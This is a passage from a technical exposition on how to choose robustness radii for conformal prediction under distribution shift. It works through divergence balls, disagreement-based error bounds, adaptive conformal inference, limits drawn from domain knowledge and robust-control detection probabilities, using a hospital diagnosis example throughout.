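Wasserstein distance avoids the half-cells problem because mass needs to move only a short way to fill the empty cells. With a billion cells, the distance is about 0.00001. Rare events can still affect it, however. If one record in 20,000 moves by a distance r, the Wasserstein distance rises by r/20,000, which has no upper limit unless the data have a known range. Even with a known range, the error in estimating the distance shrinks as slowly as the Wasserstein sampling radius, at the rate n^(−1/d) for d-dimensional data.

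*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) bounds the deployment risk by the source risk plus the radius ρ times the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the input. The paper describes these terms as computable, but it does not estimate ρ, which is either a design choice or an upper confidence limit that someone else has to supply. The bound also assumes covariate shift.

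### Inputs and conditional shift

All these estimates compare only inputs. Under covariate shift, the divergence between the inputs equals the divergence between the full records, so an upper bound on it would also be a safe radius for the scores. Under conditional shift, that bound can be far too small. In the example of the new virus, the admission records can look exactly like last year's while the classifier's most confident lists omit the true diagnosis.

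More unlabelled records do not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, using two worlds with the same labelled source data and the same deployment inputs. In the first world, a disease occurs only among patients whose records fit it well, while in the second it also occurs among patients whose records fit it badly, so its scores are higher. A method without deployment labels must treat the two worlds alike. If it covers the disease in both, it will put the disease on lists unnecessarily in the first.

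The proof allows any joint shift, so it does not apply if the user can justify covariate shift, a limit on the likelihood ratio of the full records, or another link between source and deployment. Researchers have looked for empirical links between changes in the inputs and changes in the labels, but users cannot confirm from unlabelled data that such a link holds in a new deployment.

Lou and Luo put both sources of error into one formula. With high probability, the miscoverage of their weighted sets is at most

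α + Δ_w × Δ_s + Δ_shift + sampling error.

Here Δ_w is the average absolute error in the weights, Δ_s is half the largest difference in miss rate between kinds of input, and Δ_shift measures the change in Y given X. If the hospital ignores the age shift by weighting everyone equally, Δ_w is twice the total variation, or 0.6. At its threshold, the lists miss 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, so Δ_s is 0.125. The product of Δ_w and Δ_s is 0.075, which equals the coverage the hospital lost.

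The formula implies that errors in the weights do almost no harm when a score has a similar miss rate for every kind of patient. But Lou and Luo state that the data do not determine Δ_w and that unlabelled deployment data cannot be used to estimate Δ_shift. A small effective sample size can be a sign of problems, but problems can also exist when it is large.

### Bounding the error through disagreement

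Another approach skips the distance and bounds the classifier's error on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second model, the critic, to agree with the hospital's classifier on old records and disagree with it on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on new records minus the rate on old ones. If even the most hostile simple critic achieves only a small discrepancy, they argue, the true diagnoses probably don't depart much further from the classifier's guesses either. Their method, Dis², gives the bound

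new error ≤ old error + discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n_S and n_T are the numbers of old and new records. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of 10,000 old records, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of those and 25% of 10,000 new ones. With δ = 0.01, the new error is at most 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.034 = 0.344.

The bound holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling rule. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend it by pointing to evidence that simple functions of a network's internal features often remain accurate under shift. They also assume that the same labelling rule applies to old and new data, so the bound does not cover the case of the new virus.

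Mishra and Liu (2025) try to make the bound less pessimistic with overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD). The Dis² critic is trained to agree with the classifier on old records and disagree with it on new ones. Where old and new records overlap, these goals conflict, and in practice the critic disagrees more than it should. ODD uses a second classifier, which separates old from new records, to reduce the reward for disagreeing in the overlap. The bound then also assumes that the original classifier's error in the overlap is no greater on new data than on old.

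They compared the methods on ten image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy and the share of predictions that were valid, meaning no higher than the true accuracy. "Features" and "outputs" show which part of the network the critic uses. Domain-adversarial training trains the network to make features from the old and new data look alike.

| Method | Average error, other training | Valid, other training | Valid, domain-adversarial training |
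|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², features | 0.284 | 100% | 100% |
| Dis², outputs | 0.153 | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| ODD, features | 0.254 | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| ODD, outputs | 0.119 | 93.4% | 73.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.066 | 28.6% | 20.0% |

Average thresholded confidence predicts accuracy from the model's confidence and is not meant as a bound. Its estimates were the closest on average, but they usually overestimated accuracy. ODD was more accurate than Dis² but valid less often. With δ = 0.01, both should have been valid at least 99% of the time. The results were worst with domain-adversarial training, which can make old and new data look alike by removing the information that separates them.

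Both methods also train the critic on a smooth substitute for the discrepancy, because a count of disagreements is not smooth. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the best critic for the substitute need not be the best for the real discrepancy, even with unlimited data. With ten classes, the Dis² substitute can favour agreement on inputs that are between 0.56 and 1 times as common in the old data as in the new, where disagreeing would increase the discrepancy. When it does, the bound is too low.

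Marchant and colleagues propose a substitute without this flaw. It found the larger discrepancy of the two in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But for small δ, bounds from both substitutes still failed more often than δ allows. A better substitute finds a stronger critic within the permitted class, but the true labelling rule may still be one that no critic in that class can express.

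Critics of this kind are more convincing when used to detect harmful shift. Marchant and colleagues tested for it on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, using the disagreement rate on only 20 unlabelled patients. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) was 0.98 with their substitute and 0.91 with an earlier one.

None of these numbers is a radius. The hospital's lists depend on the classifier's scores, and a bound on the error of its first guess does not limit how far those scores have moved.

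### What a few hundred labels can settle

With confirmed diagnoses, the hospital can compute new patients' scores and compare them with last year's without using an f-divergence. Let F(q) be the share of calibration scores at or below q, and let G(q) be the coverage of threshold q, which is the probability that a new patient's score is at or below q. If F and G never differ by more than D, coverage is at least F(q) − D at every threshold q.

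D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two distribution functions. Unlike the distances in the earlier examples, it has a simple upper limit. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the distribution function of m independent scores differs from the true one by more than ε at some threshold with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). For 500 labelled patients, ε is 0.061 at 95% confidence. The result assumes only that the 500 patients are a random sample of the new population, and it holds for any shape of distribution and any kind of shift.

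A sample cannot determine the total variation distance, because that distance depends on every event, including membership in an arbitrary collection of tiny cells. A sample is quite informative about the gap D, which depends only on events of the form "the score is at most q". Even with labels, though, some distances can't be measured. For example, extremely high scores that the sample missed can make the chi-squared divergence between the score distributions arbitrarily large.

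*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, gives another reason to look beyond total variation. Two shifts with the same total variation between score distributions can reduce coverage by very different amounts, depending on whether the scores change near the threshold. The paper shows that if the calibration scores have a density of at most L, coverage changes by at most √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the score distributions. For L = 1 and W = 0.01, the bound is 0.14, so it allows a considerable loss of coverage even when the scores move little on average. Across six regression datasets on aircraft noise, traffic and epidemics, W tracked the loss of coverage more consistently than total variation or KL.

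For a 90% target, the gap D raises the required level to 0.90 + D, just as a total variation radius does. With 500 labels and an observed gap of 0.03, D is at most 0.091 and the level is 0.991. If the observed gap exceeds 0.039, the level passes 1 and the lists have to include everything. The change in age mix produced a gap of at least 0.075, so 500 labels would be too few to make the old calibration data usable with this adjustment. With 10,000 labels, the sampling error falls to 0.014, and an observed gap of 0.075 requires a level of 0.989.

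### Recalibration, and the radius that remains

A simpler option is for the hospital to discard last year's scores and calibrate on the 500 new ones. Ordinary split conformal prediction uses the 451st smallest score as the threshold, which gives an average coverage of 90%. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that its own threshold covers at least 90%, it needs the 462nd smallest score, by a binomial calculation. That is the 0.924 quantile of the new scores, whereas the gap method would need at least the 0.961 quantile of the old scores, even if the two samples matched perfectly.

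Recalibration is less efficient for losses that can rise as the lists grow, such as one that penalises wrong diagnoses as well as missing ones. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that choosing among M candidate thresholds with n examples can push the risk above its target by order √(log M / n), and that this rate is unavoidable with the usual selection rule. For 500 examples, 100 thresholds and a loss between 0 and 1, their explicit bound on this excess is 0.080, so the hospital would have to aim for a risk of 0.02 to guarantee one of at most 0.10.

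For coverage, then, measuring the shift to correct an old threshold makes little sense once enough new labels exist. The hospital still needs a radius because the new threshold is valid for the months in which the 500 patients arrived, but the hospital will use it in later months and its patients keep changing. The ball is now centred on the recent data, so its radius has to cover only the next shift. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1 and a 90% target, the hospital would take the 488th of the 500 new scores.

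The 500 patients also have to be representative of all patients. If doctors confirm easy diagnoses within days and difficult ones after months, the first 500 labels will come mostly from easy cases. The recalibrated threshold would then be too low from the start, even without any future shift.

The old comparison is still useful as a record of how far scores moved in one year. For D, labelled data provide the upper limits that a reference class of past shifts needs, but the samples have to be large. With ten years of 1,000 records each, limits that hold for all ten distributions at 95% confidence have a sampling error of 0.055 per year. Comparing two years therefore adds 0.109 to each observed gap, which alone is too much for a 90% target. With 10,000 records a year, the comparison adds 0.035.

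### Coverage for each diagnosis

Five hundred labels are enough for average coverage but not for a promise about every disease. Han and colleagues work out the cost of such a promise when the user makes no assumption about the shift. Their audit takes labelled deployment examples of each of K classes and sets a separate threshold for each, with confidence 1 − δ that all K thresholds are high enough at once. A class gets a finite threshold only if it has at least

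log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α)

examples, rounded up. For 60 diagnoses, a 90% target and 95% confidence, that is 74 each, or 4,440 in total.

Those labels are only enough to make the thresholds finite. To bring every threshold within ε of the best one, the total number of labels has to grow in proportion to K log K / ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no procedure using fixed numbers per class can improve on this rate in the worst case. Labels for rare diseases are also harder to collect, since finding 74 cases of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 takes about 74,000 confirmed diagnoses.

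In their experiments on recordings of 60 human actions, a threshold set with data from one group of people covered 88% of examples from other people overall, but only 70% for the worst action. Setting a separate threshold for each action, with data from the same first group, raised the lowest coverage for any action to 77%. On another dataset with different sensors, overall coverage fell to about 50% and the lowest coverage fell to almost zero, with or without separate thresholds.

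The audit's confidence requires much larger prediction sets when labels are few. With 79 labels per action, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. Ordinary calibration lacks the audit's joint guarantee, and without one, coverage can fall well below the target for some classes. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) reports that on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings in 1,000 classes, the worst class had a coverage of about 0.53 against a target of 0.90 with 15 labels per class. With five or fewer, every prediction set contained all 1,000 classes.

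### Labels that arrive over time

If the hospital learns each patient's diagnosis soon after making the list, it can do without a radius and correct itself as it goes. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It replaces the fixed α with a value α_t that changes after every patient. The list for patient t uses the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores, and afterwards

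α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the list missed the diagnosis and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next list longer. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T patients,

(number of misses) − αT = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / γ.

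When α_t falls to 0 or below, the lists include every diagnosis, so no miss can occur and α_t rises. When it reaches 1, the lists are empty, so every list misses and α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the long-run miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT). This holds for any sequence of patients, including one chosen by an adversary, however far or often the distribution shifts.

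With a step size of γ = 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the limit is 0.18 after 1,000 patients and 0.018 after 10,000, so the guarantee is uninformative for a long time. Increasing γ to 0.05 reduces the limit after 1,000 patients to 0.019, but makes the lists change length abruptly after every miss.

The same equation gives the number of extra misses during adaptation. Suppose that after a shift the hospital needs the 0.95 quantile of its old scores instead of the 0.90 quantile. By the time α_t has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, the lists have missed 0.05/0.005 = 10 more diagnoses than the target allows. Later periods of higher coverage can bring the average back to 90% without helping those ten patients.

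A guarantee of average coverage over time also ensures little for any one patient. A method could meet a 90% target by listing every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth. Adaptive conformal inference is not designed to behave like that, but its long-run guarantee does not rule it out, nor does it rule out consistently missing a rare disease.

The method also depends on prompt and complete feedback. If a diagnosis takes a month to confirm, α_t responds to last month's patients. If doctors never confirm the diagnoses of patients who go home early, the guarantee covers only the patients whose outcomes enter the update. A hospital still has to choose a radius if it must state its coverage before the first patient arrives or cannot accept a short run of misses.

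## Bounding the radius by knowledge of the domain

A hospital that has to state its coverage before the first patient arrives cannot wait for data on the shift, but it may know limits on what can change. For example, a doctor may be confident that a disease will become at most twice as common, or a manufacturer may guarantee that a thermometer reads within half a degree of the true temperature. Some of these limits convert directly into a radius. Others restrict the possible shifts in ways that a ball cannot express, and the hospital can then do better with a set of a different shape.

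### Two statements and their radii

Suppose a doctor expects the prevalence of a disease to rise from 5% to at most 10% of patients. Nothing else changes, so patients with the disease look as they did last year, and so do patients without it. At 10%, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2 for patients with the disease and 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 for everyone else. By the two-outcome formula, the chi-squared divergence is 0.05² / (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.026.

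A manager makes the weaker statement that the hospital may later use the classifier on only a subgroup of today's patients, one that makes up at least a third of last year's records. In the extreme case, the subgroup's share rises from 1/3 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 3 inside the subgroup and 0 outside it.

| Statement | Chi-squared | KL | TV | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
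| Prevalence may rise from 5% to 10% | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Use may concentrate wholly on one third of the data | 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 3 |

The starting share matters as much as the size of the change. A rise from 2% to 7% is also five percentage points, but its chi-squared divergence is 0.064. If the disease did not occur last year, the divergence is infinite. The divergence also grows with the square of the change, so an error in the expert's forecast can make the radius much too small. If prevalence reaches 15% instead of 10%, the true divergence is 0.105, four times the radius.

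The hospital can combine statements about different parts of the record. If one limits the divergence of the inputs to ρ₁ and another limits the divergence of the outcome given each input to ρ₂, the total ρ satisfies

1 + 2ρ ≤ (1 + 2ρ₁)(1 + 2ρ₂).

Two limits of 0.1 give a total of at most 0.22. For KL, the limits simply add.

### What a ball wastes

A limit on the likelihood ratio gives a guarantee without a ball. If no kind of case becomes more than u times as common, the miss rate can grow at most u-fold, so the hospital needs the quantile at level 1 − α/u. The table compares this level with those that the three balls require for a 90% target.

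| What the hospital uses | Prevalence rises from 5% to 10% | Use concentrates on one third |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 0.950 | 0.967 |
| Chi-squared ball | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| KL ball | 0.950 | 0.9999993 |
| TV ball | 0.950 | Include every label |

For the rise in prevalence, all four methods give the same level. In each method's worst case, the lists miss exactly the patients with this disease, whose share of all patients rises from 5% to 10%, which is the permitted miss rate. The methods agree only because of these particular numbers. With a 95% target, the likelihood ratio gives a level of 0.975, the chi-squared ball gives 0.981, and the TV ball forces the lists to include every diagnosis.

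For the subgroup, the chi-squared ball of radius 1 contains every distribution whose likelihood ratio is at most 3, but it also contains others. At the 0.995 quantile, the lists miss about 0.46% of last year's patients, and the worst distribution in the ball makes those patients 22 times as common, which the manager has already ruled out. Protecting against every distribution in the chi-squared ball raises the smallest usable calibration set from 29 records to 218, and the KL ball would need about 1.5 million.

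*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes the same kind of limit as a proportion. The user states the smallest share of today's data that could make up all future data, and the method estimates the average loss on the worst subset of that size. This is equivalent to limiting the likelihood ratio, so a proportion of one third corresponds to a maximum ratio of 3.

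If the manager can name the subgroup, the hospital does not need a robust method. It can calibrate on the 333 of its 999 records that belong to the subgroup, using the 301st score as the threshold. If next year's patients may be any mixture of today's patients and the subgroup, the hospital uses the higher of this threshold and the one calibrated on all 999 records.

Once the hospital knows which disease is becoming more common, it also has little loss of coverage to guard against. Suppose the ordinary lists cover 70% of patients with the disease and 91% of the others, which gives 90% overall. If prevalence doubles, coverage falls to 88.9%. The worst case over the chi-squared ball is 83.1%, because it is calculated without the lists' coverage for this disease, which the hospital can check.

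A slight error in the limit reduces coverage only moderately. If use concentrates on a fifth of the data instead of a third, the ratio is 5, and lists built for a ratio of 3 still cover at least 1 − 5 × 0.0333 = 83.3% of patients. If 1% of next year's patients are of a kind never seen before and the rest stay within the limit, coverage is at least 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. The hospital can allow for that 1% in advance by using the 0.970 quantile instead of the 0.967.

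### A ball for conditional shift only

An expert often knows more about which patients will come than about how their diseases will change. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) correct for covariate shift by weighting and use a ball only for conditional shift. The distribution of X may change by any amount, as long as no new kinds of input appear. For almost every x, the new distribution of Y given X = x must have an f-divergence of at most ρ from the old one.

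Their algorithm, weighted robust conformal prediction (WRCP), has four steps:

1. Split the labelled records into two halves. Fit the model on one half and compute scores on the other.
2. Split the unlabelled deployment records into two halves as well. To handle patients in one half, estimate the likelihood ratio w(x) with a classifier trained on the other half and on old records.
3. Give each calibration score a weight proportional to w for that record. Add a score of infinity with the new patient's own weight, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
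4. Use the weighted quantile at level g⁻¹(1 − α) as the threshold, where g⁻¹ is the same function as in the method of Cauchois and colleagues, calculated with the conditional radius ρ.

A user who already knows w can skip the classifier, so an expert can supply the covariate shift before deployment. A planner who expects the share of older patients to rise from 20% to 50% would enter a weight of 2.5 for older patients and 0.625 for the rest.

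If the weights are exact, coverage is at least 1 − α for every f-divergence that allows a finite threshold. The proof starts with patients who have the new inputs but the old conditional distribution. With weighting, the lists cover these patients with probability at least g⁻¹(1 − α). A conditional shift can then lower coverage at each x, but not below g applied to its former value. Because g is convex, the average of these lower limits over all inputs is at least g applied to the average coverage, and so at least 1 − α.

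Handling the expected shift separately can lower the required quantile considerably. Suppose the hospital expects the change in age mix and allows a further conditional shift of 0.01 in chi-squared. A single ball covering both shifts has a radius of 0.297 and requires the 0.987 quantile, whereas WRCP requires the weighted 0.935 quantile. If older patients' miss rate remains six times that of younger patients, the weighted 0.935 quantile is about the 0.963 quantile of the unweighted scores.

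With estimated weights, the guarantee weakens by at most

½ × g′ × (average absolute error of the weights),

where g′ is the slope of g at the level used. For a 90% target and the chi-squared divergence, the slope is 1.25 at ρ = 0.01 and about 11 at ρ = 1. An average error of 0.1 in the weights can therefore cost about 6 percentage points of coverage at the smaller radius. At the larger one this bound allows a loss of 57 points, although an earlier line of the proof gives a tighter limit of 28. A large conditional radius makes accurate weights more important.

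The second version of the algorithm, D-WRCP, also fits a model of how scores depend on x. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two models' errors, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, so a small error in one model can offset a larger error in the other.

Ai and Ren tested both versions on simulated data with 50 features, 2,000 training records and 2,000 test records. They moved the mean of two features by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations and added a conditional shift with a KL divergence of 0.01. In 100 runs with a 90% coverage target, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell below the target. Ai and Ren's two versions had almost exactly 90% coverage when ρ was 0.01 and stayed reasonably close as ρ rose to 0.025. The method of Cauchois and colleagues, which uses a ball for the joint shift, was much too conservative and often returned infinite intervals.

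Coverage with the correct radius had no slack because the conditional shift was the worst one possible in a KL ball of radius 0.01 for a 90% target. It made residuals beyond 1.86 standard deviations 1.59 times as common, raising their share from 6.3% of the old data to 10% of the new. The joint ball needs a radius of 0.65 because the strongest covariate shift adds 0.64 to the KL divergence. That radius requires the 0.99994 quantile and therefore more than 17,000 calibration scores, but each run had 1,000.

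They then used three real or partly real datasets with an 80% target:

- A study of 10,391 students, with simulated outcomes, in which they predicted how untreated students would have done with the treatment.
- Census records, with New York as the source and South Dakota as the target, in which they predicted whether income exceeded $50,000.
- Two studies of people's willingness to share COVID-19 headlines, with 811 participants in the first and 1,583 in the replication.

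On all three, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction undercovered, the joint ball overcovered, and the new methods came close to 80% coverage for a wide range of ρ. The experiments used KL radii up to 0.04. This range is narrower than it looks, because the required level rises only from 0.838 to 0.896 as the radius increases from 0.005 to 0.04. The experiments also do not show that a user could have chosen this range without labelled target data.

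Choosing the conditional radius still requires judgement. Ai and Ren suggest using knowledge of the application, a small labelled sample from the target, or a series of radii. If the chosen radius is too small, the lower limit is the same as for the joint ball, except that ρ* is now the largest conditional divergence at any x.

That maximum can make the method more cautious than a joint ball. Suppose the age mix stays the same, but the probability of a disease rises from 10% to 50% among the 5% of patients with one pattern of symptoms. The conditional divergence for these patients is 0.889, and a ball of that radius requires the 0.995 quantile. The joint divergence is only 0.044, which requires the 0.959 quantile. Separating the two kinds of shift helps when the covariate shift is large and the conditional shift is spread fairly evenly over patients. Ai and Ren define the chi-squared divergence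 without the factor 1/2 used here.

### Limits on named mechanisms

Experts often think about the causes of distribution shift. For example, they may expect a new guideline to change how often doctors order a blood test, but not to change the patients or their illnesses. A model that uses the presence of a test as a sign of disease could become less accurate, although no one has stated a limit on any divergence between the old and new distributions.

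Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user mark some variables as immutable, meaning their distribution stays fixed, and others as mutable. To study test ordering, the user fixes the distribution of age and medical history and lets the rate of test orders change for patients with a given age and history. For one diagnostic model, the worst 60% of the data under an unrestricted covariate shift had a very different age distribution from the original data. Fixing the patient population removed that change and left only the change in orders.

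A limit on proportions can still permit absurd shifts. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A worst-case subset of 20% of patients can consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, because each makes up 27% of its group. This amounts to a policy of testing only healthy patients, which no hospital would adopt. Even a subset of one third can have testing rates of 81% for healthy patients and 19% for sick ones.

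Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a few parameters. They add a shift δ to the log-odds that a patient is tested, and the user limits δ. If δ is the same for everyone and lies between −2 and 2, the testing rate stays between 5% and 73% for healthy patients and between 27% and 95% for sick patients. A doctor can judge whether those rates are plausible. The chi-squared divergence at either extreme is 0.334, and a ball of that radius would require the 0.988 quantile for a 90% target.

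The ball also limits only the size of a shift, not its direction. In a simulation of this example, a small increase in testing slightly improved the model, a large increase made it worse, and a decrease did more harm than an increase of the same size.

With many parameters, finding the worst shift is difficult. Each shift corresponds to reweighting the existing data, but the reweighted loss can be very noisy, and searching for its maximum is hard in general. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation around δ = 0:

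loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + δᵀG + ½ δᵀHδ.

For a single uniform shift in test ordering, G is the average covariance between the loss and the decision to test, among patients with the same characteristics. A user can estimate G and the matrix H from the original data, and standard algorithms then quickly find the worst δ of length at most λ. The method applies to coverage as well as accuracy, because the loss can be 1 when a list misses the diagnosis and 0 otherwise.

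They tested it on synthetic photographs of faces, with a classifier that predicts gender. The shift had 31 parameters, which set the frequency of attributes such as baldness and lipstick in groups defined by age and gender. With λ = 2, the worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, against a predicted 86.3%. One of these shifts raised the share of bald older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of bald young men from 37.8% to 21.4%. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. With λ = 8, accuracy fell by 23 points.

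The bound λ is therefore another radius, and a doctor can't interpret λ = 2 by itself. But the user can look at the worst shift it permits, add a constraint to rule out an implausible feature of that shift, and repeat. A divergence ball offers no comparable way to rule out implausible shifts.

The result is an estimate and does not certify a worst case, because the quadratic approximation can be wrong for large shifts. The method also needs records of every variable whose mechanism changes. In the face experiment it covered changes in how often attributes occur together, but not changes in how faces with given attributes look. Thams and colleagues warn that if the specified shifts miss important real changes, the worst-case loss can be misleadingly low. Subbaswamy and colleagues similarly note that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model performs during events that occur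 only in intensive care.

### Limits on physical changes

A thermometer's tolerance of half a degree directly limits how far each reading can be from the true temperature. This limit requires no likelihood ratio, and because it applies to each reading, it holds even if every thermometer in the building errs in the same direction.

Aolaritei and colleagues convert such a limit to scores with a constant k, the most that a score can change per degree. If the hospital can run its classifier on altered records, it can often use a lower threshold. For each calibration record, it computes the highest score that the true diagnosis could get if the temperature moved by up to half a degree either way. It then sets the threshold at the ordinary conformal quantile of these worst scores. A new patient's actual score is never above the worst score for the reading that the old thermometer would have given,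 and that worst score is exchangeable with the calibration records' worst scores. Coverage is therefore at least 90%. This method raises the threshold only as much as scores near it can move, whereas k depends on the most sensitive record anywhere.

Finding the exact maximum is easy for one temperature but usually impractical for an image in which every pixel may change. For such an image, the hospital has to use a safe upper limit that may be much too high.

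Tolerances apply only to working equipment. A broken thermometer can read anything, so the share of faulty readings becomes the global radius of a Lévy-Prokhorov set. If the hospital allows for 2% and the true share is 5%, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 87%. Maintenance records can support the 2% estimate, but they come from earlier equipment and may not predict a bad batch. A limit on measurement error also doesn't cover changes in the patient mix or the diseases, so the hospital needs separate limits for those.

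### Comparing hidden influences with measured ones

Conditional shift often comes from something the records omit. If an unrecorded habit causes a disease and becomes more common, patients with identical records will have the disease more often.

Researchers in causal inference face a similar problem when they estimate a treatment's effect from medical records. Patients who received a drug may differ from those who didn't in ways nobody recorded. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher assumes a limit on how strongly such hidden factors affect who gets the treatment and then recalculates the effect.

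One common limit is the marginal Γ-selection model, which Ai and Ren attribute to Tan (2006). It bounds the likelihood ratio for the outcome, given the recorded features, between 1/Γ and Γ. With Γ = 2, a 90% guarantee requires the 0.95 quantile, after weighting for any covariate shift. The model fails if a hidden factor has a very strong effect on a few people, because Γ is then infinite. The f-sensitivity model of Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022) limits an average instead, as an f-divergence does.

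Ai and Ren show that their method applies to predicting every patient's outcome under treatment from the records of treated patients. The weights are proportional to 1/e(x), where e(x) is the probability that a patient with features x receives the treatment. The conditional divergence is at most (1 − e(x))ρ, because the treated patients with those features already follow the distribution in the records. If 60% of patients with features x receive the treatment, the bound is 0.4ρ.

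Benchmarking uses the measured features to set a scale for the limit. The analyst removes a recorded feature, measures how much its absence matters, and then asks experts whether any unrecorded factor could matter more. Ai and Ren used the same technique on their student data, deleting two features to create a hidden influence.

For the hospital, the hidden feature could be smoking. Suppose that among patients with similar records, 30% smoke, and 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a certain disease, so the overall rate is 9.5%. If the share of smokers doubled to 60%, the rate would rise to 14%, a chi-squared divergence of 0.012. An expert who believes that no unrecorded change could have more than twice this effect would allow a rise to 18.5%, a divergence of 0.047, so doubling the allowed effect quadruples the radius.

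The hospital should repeat the calculation for several features and kinds of patient, since Ai and Ren's guarantee depends on the largest conditional divergence. It also has to watch for overlapping features. If the record still contains the date of retirement, hiding age has little effect, so age seems less important than it is and the benchmark is too low.

Benchmarking assumes that doctors already record the features that most strongly influence the diagnosis. This is reasonable for a disease they have studied for decades, because they chose those features for their influence. But benchmarking does not protect against a new virus, whose effect on the diagnosis can exceed that of every recorded feature.

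### Shifts that data could not easily reveal

Economists use a different standard of plausibility in robust control, where a decision-maker has one main model and chooses actions that work well even under the worst model near it. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that people should fear model errors small enough for random noise to hide, because larger errors would already have shown up in the available data. Their decision-maker treats the remaining doubt as permanent, since gathering enough data to resolve it would take too long.

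Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) make this precise with the detection-error probability. Let A be the main model and B the worst-case model. An analyst gets a sample of fixed length and picks the model under which it is more likely. If p_A is the probability of a wrong choice when A is true, and p_B the probability when B is true, then

p = ½ (p_A + p_B).

Two identical models give p = 0.5, and models that are easy to tell apart give a p near 0. In their method, θ sets the penalty for departing from the main model, and a smaller θ allows a worse B. They propose choosing a reasonable p and then finding the θ that produces it. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using these probabilities to keep the amount of robustness plausible.

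*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) applies the idea to a neighbourhood around a model, in which every model has a detection-error probability of at least p. It suggests values such as 1% or 5% for p. Hansen and Sargent's original approach depends on the worst case for a particular decision, whereas this radius is the same for all decisions and allows comparisons between estimators.

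A simple case shows how large the radius is. If B shifts the mean of a normal distribution slightly and the sample has n independent records, then p = Φ(−√(nρ/2)), where ρ is the KL divergence for one record and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = 2z² / n,

where z is the normal quantile at 1 − p. For 999 records, ρ is 0.0054 at p = 5% and 0.0108 at p = 1%. The choice of p therefore matters less than the number of records.

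This is a sampling radius, because it shrinks as the record grows. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) derives a similar radius, z²T/(2n), for an investor who plans over a period T and has observed returns for a period n. The investor buys no stock until n exceeds (z/SR)², where SR is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. With z = 1.96 and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4, this threshold is 24 years. With a much longer history, the radius is close to zero, even though returns could still change next year.

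The convention makes sense for Hansen and Sargent's problem, in which one unchanging process produced the history and will produce the future. For a hospital facing a shift, it can exclude the changes that matter. The change in age mix has a KL divergence of 0.223. With 999 records from each candidate population, the detection-error probability would be below 10⁻²², so the convention would dismiss the shift as implausible, even though how easily the shift can be detected has no bearing on whether the nearby clinic closes.

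Robust control also keeps the main model at the centre of the set. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) emphasises this and notes that the direction of the cautious adjustment has depended on how economists described their uncertainty. Onatski and Williams (2003) suggested that robust policy rules were aggressive because the formulations behind them gave too much weight to uncertainty about slow-moving parts of the economy. As with test ordering, a set of the wrong shape can guard against the wrong risk.

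Detection is a more natural basis for the radius once the lists are in use. Balter and Pelsser (2017) relate the radius to the two error probabilities of a hypothetical future test of whether the model still fits. A hospital could plan to compare its patients with last year's after every 50 admissions and recalibrate if they differ. The formula with n = 50 and p = 5% gives a radius of 0.11 for shifts that might go undetected at the first check.

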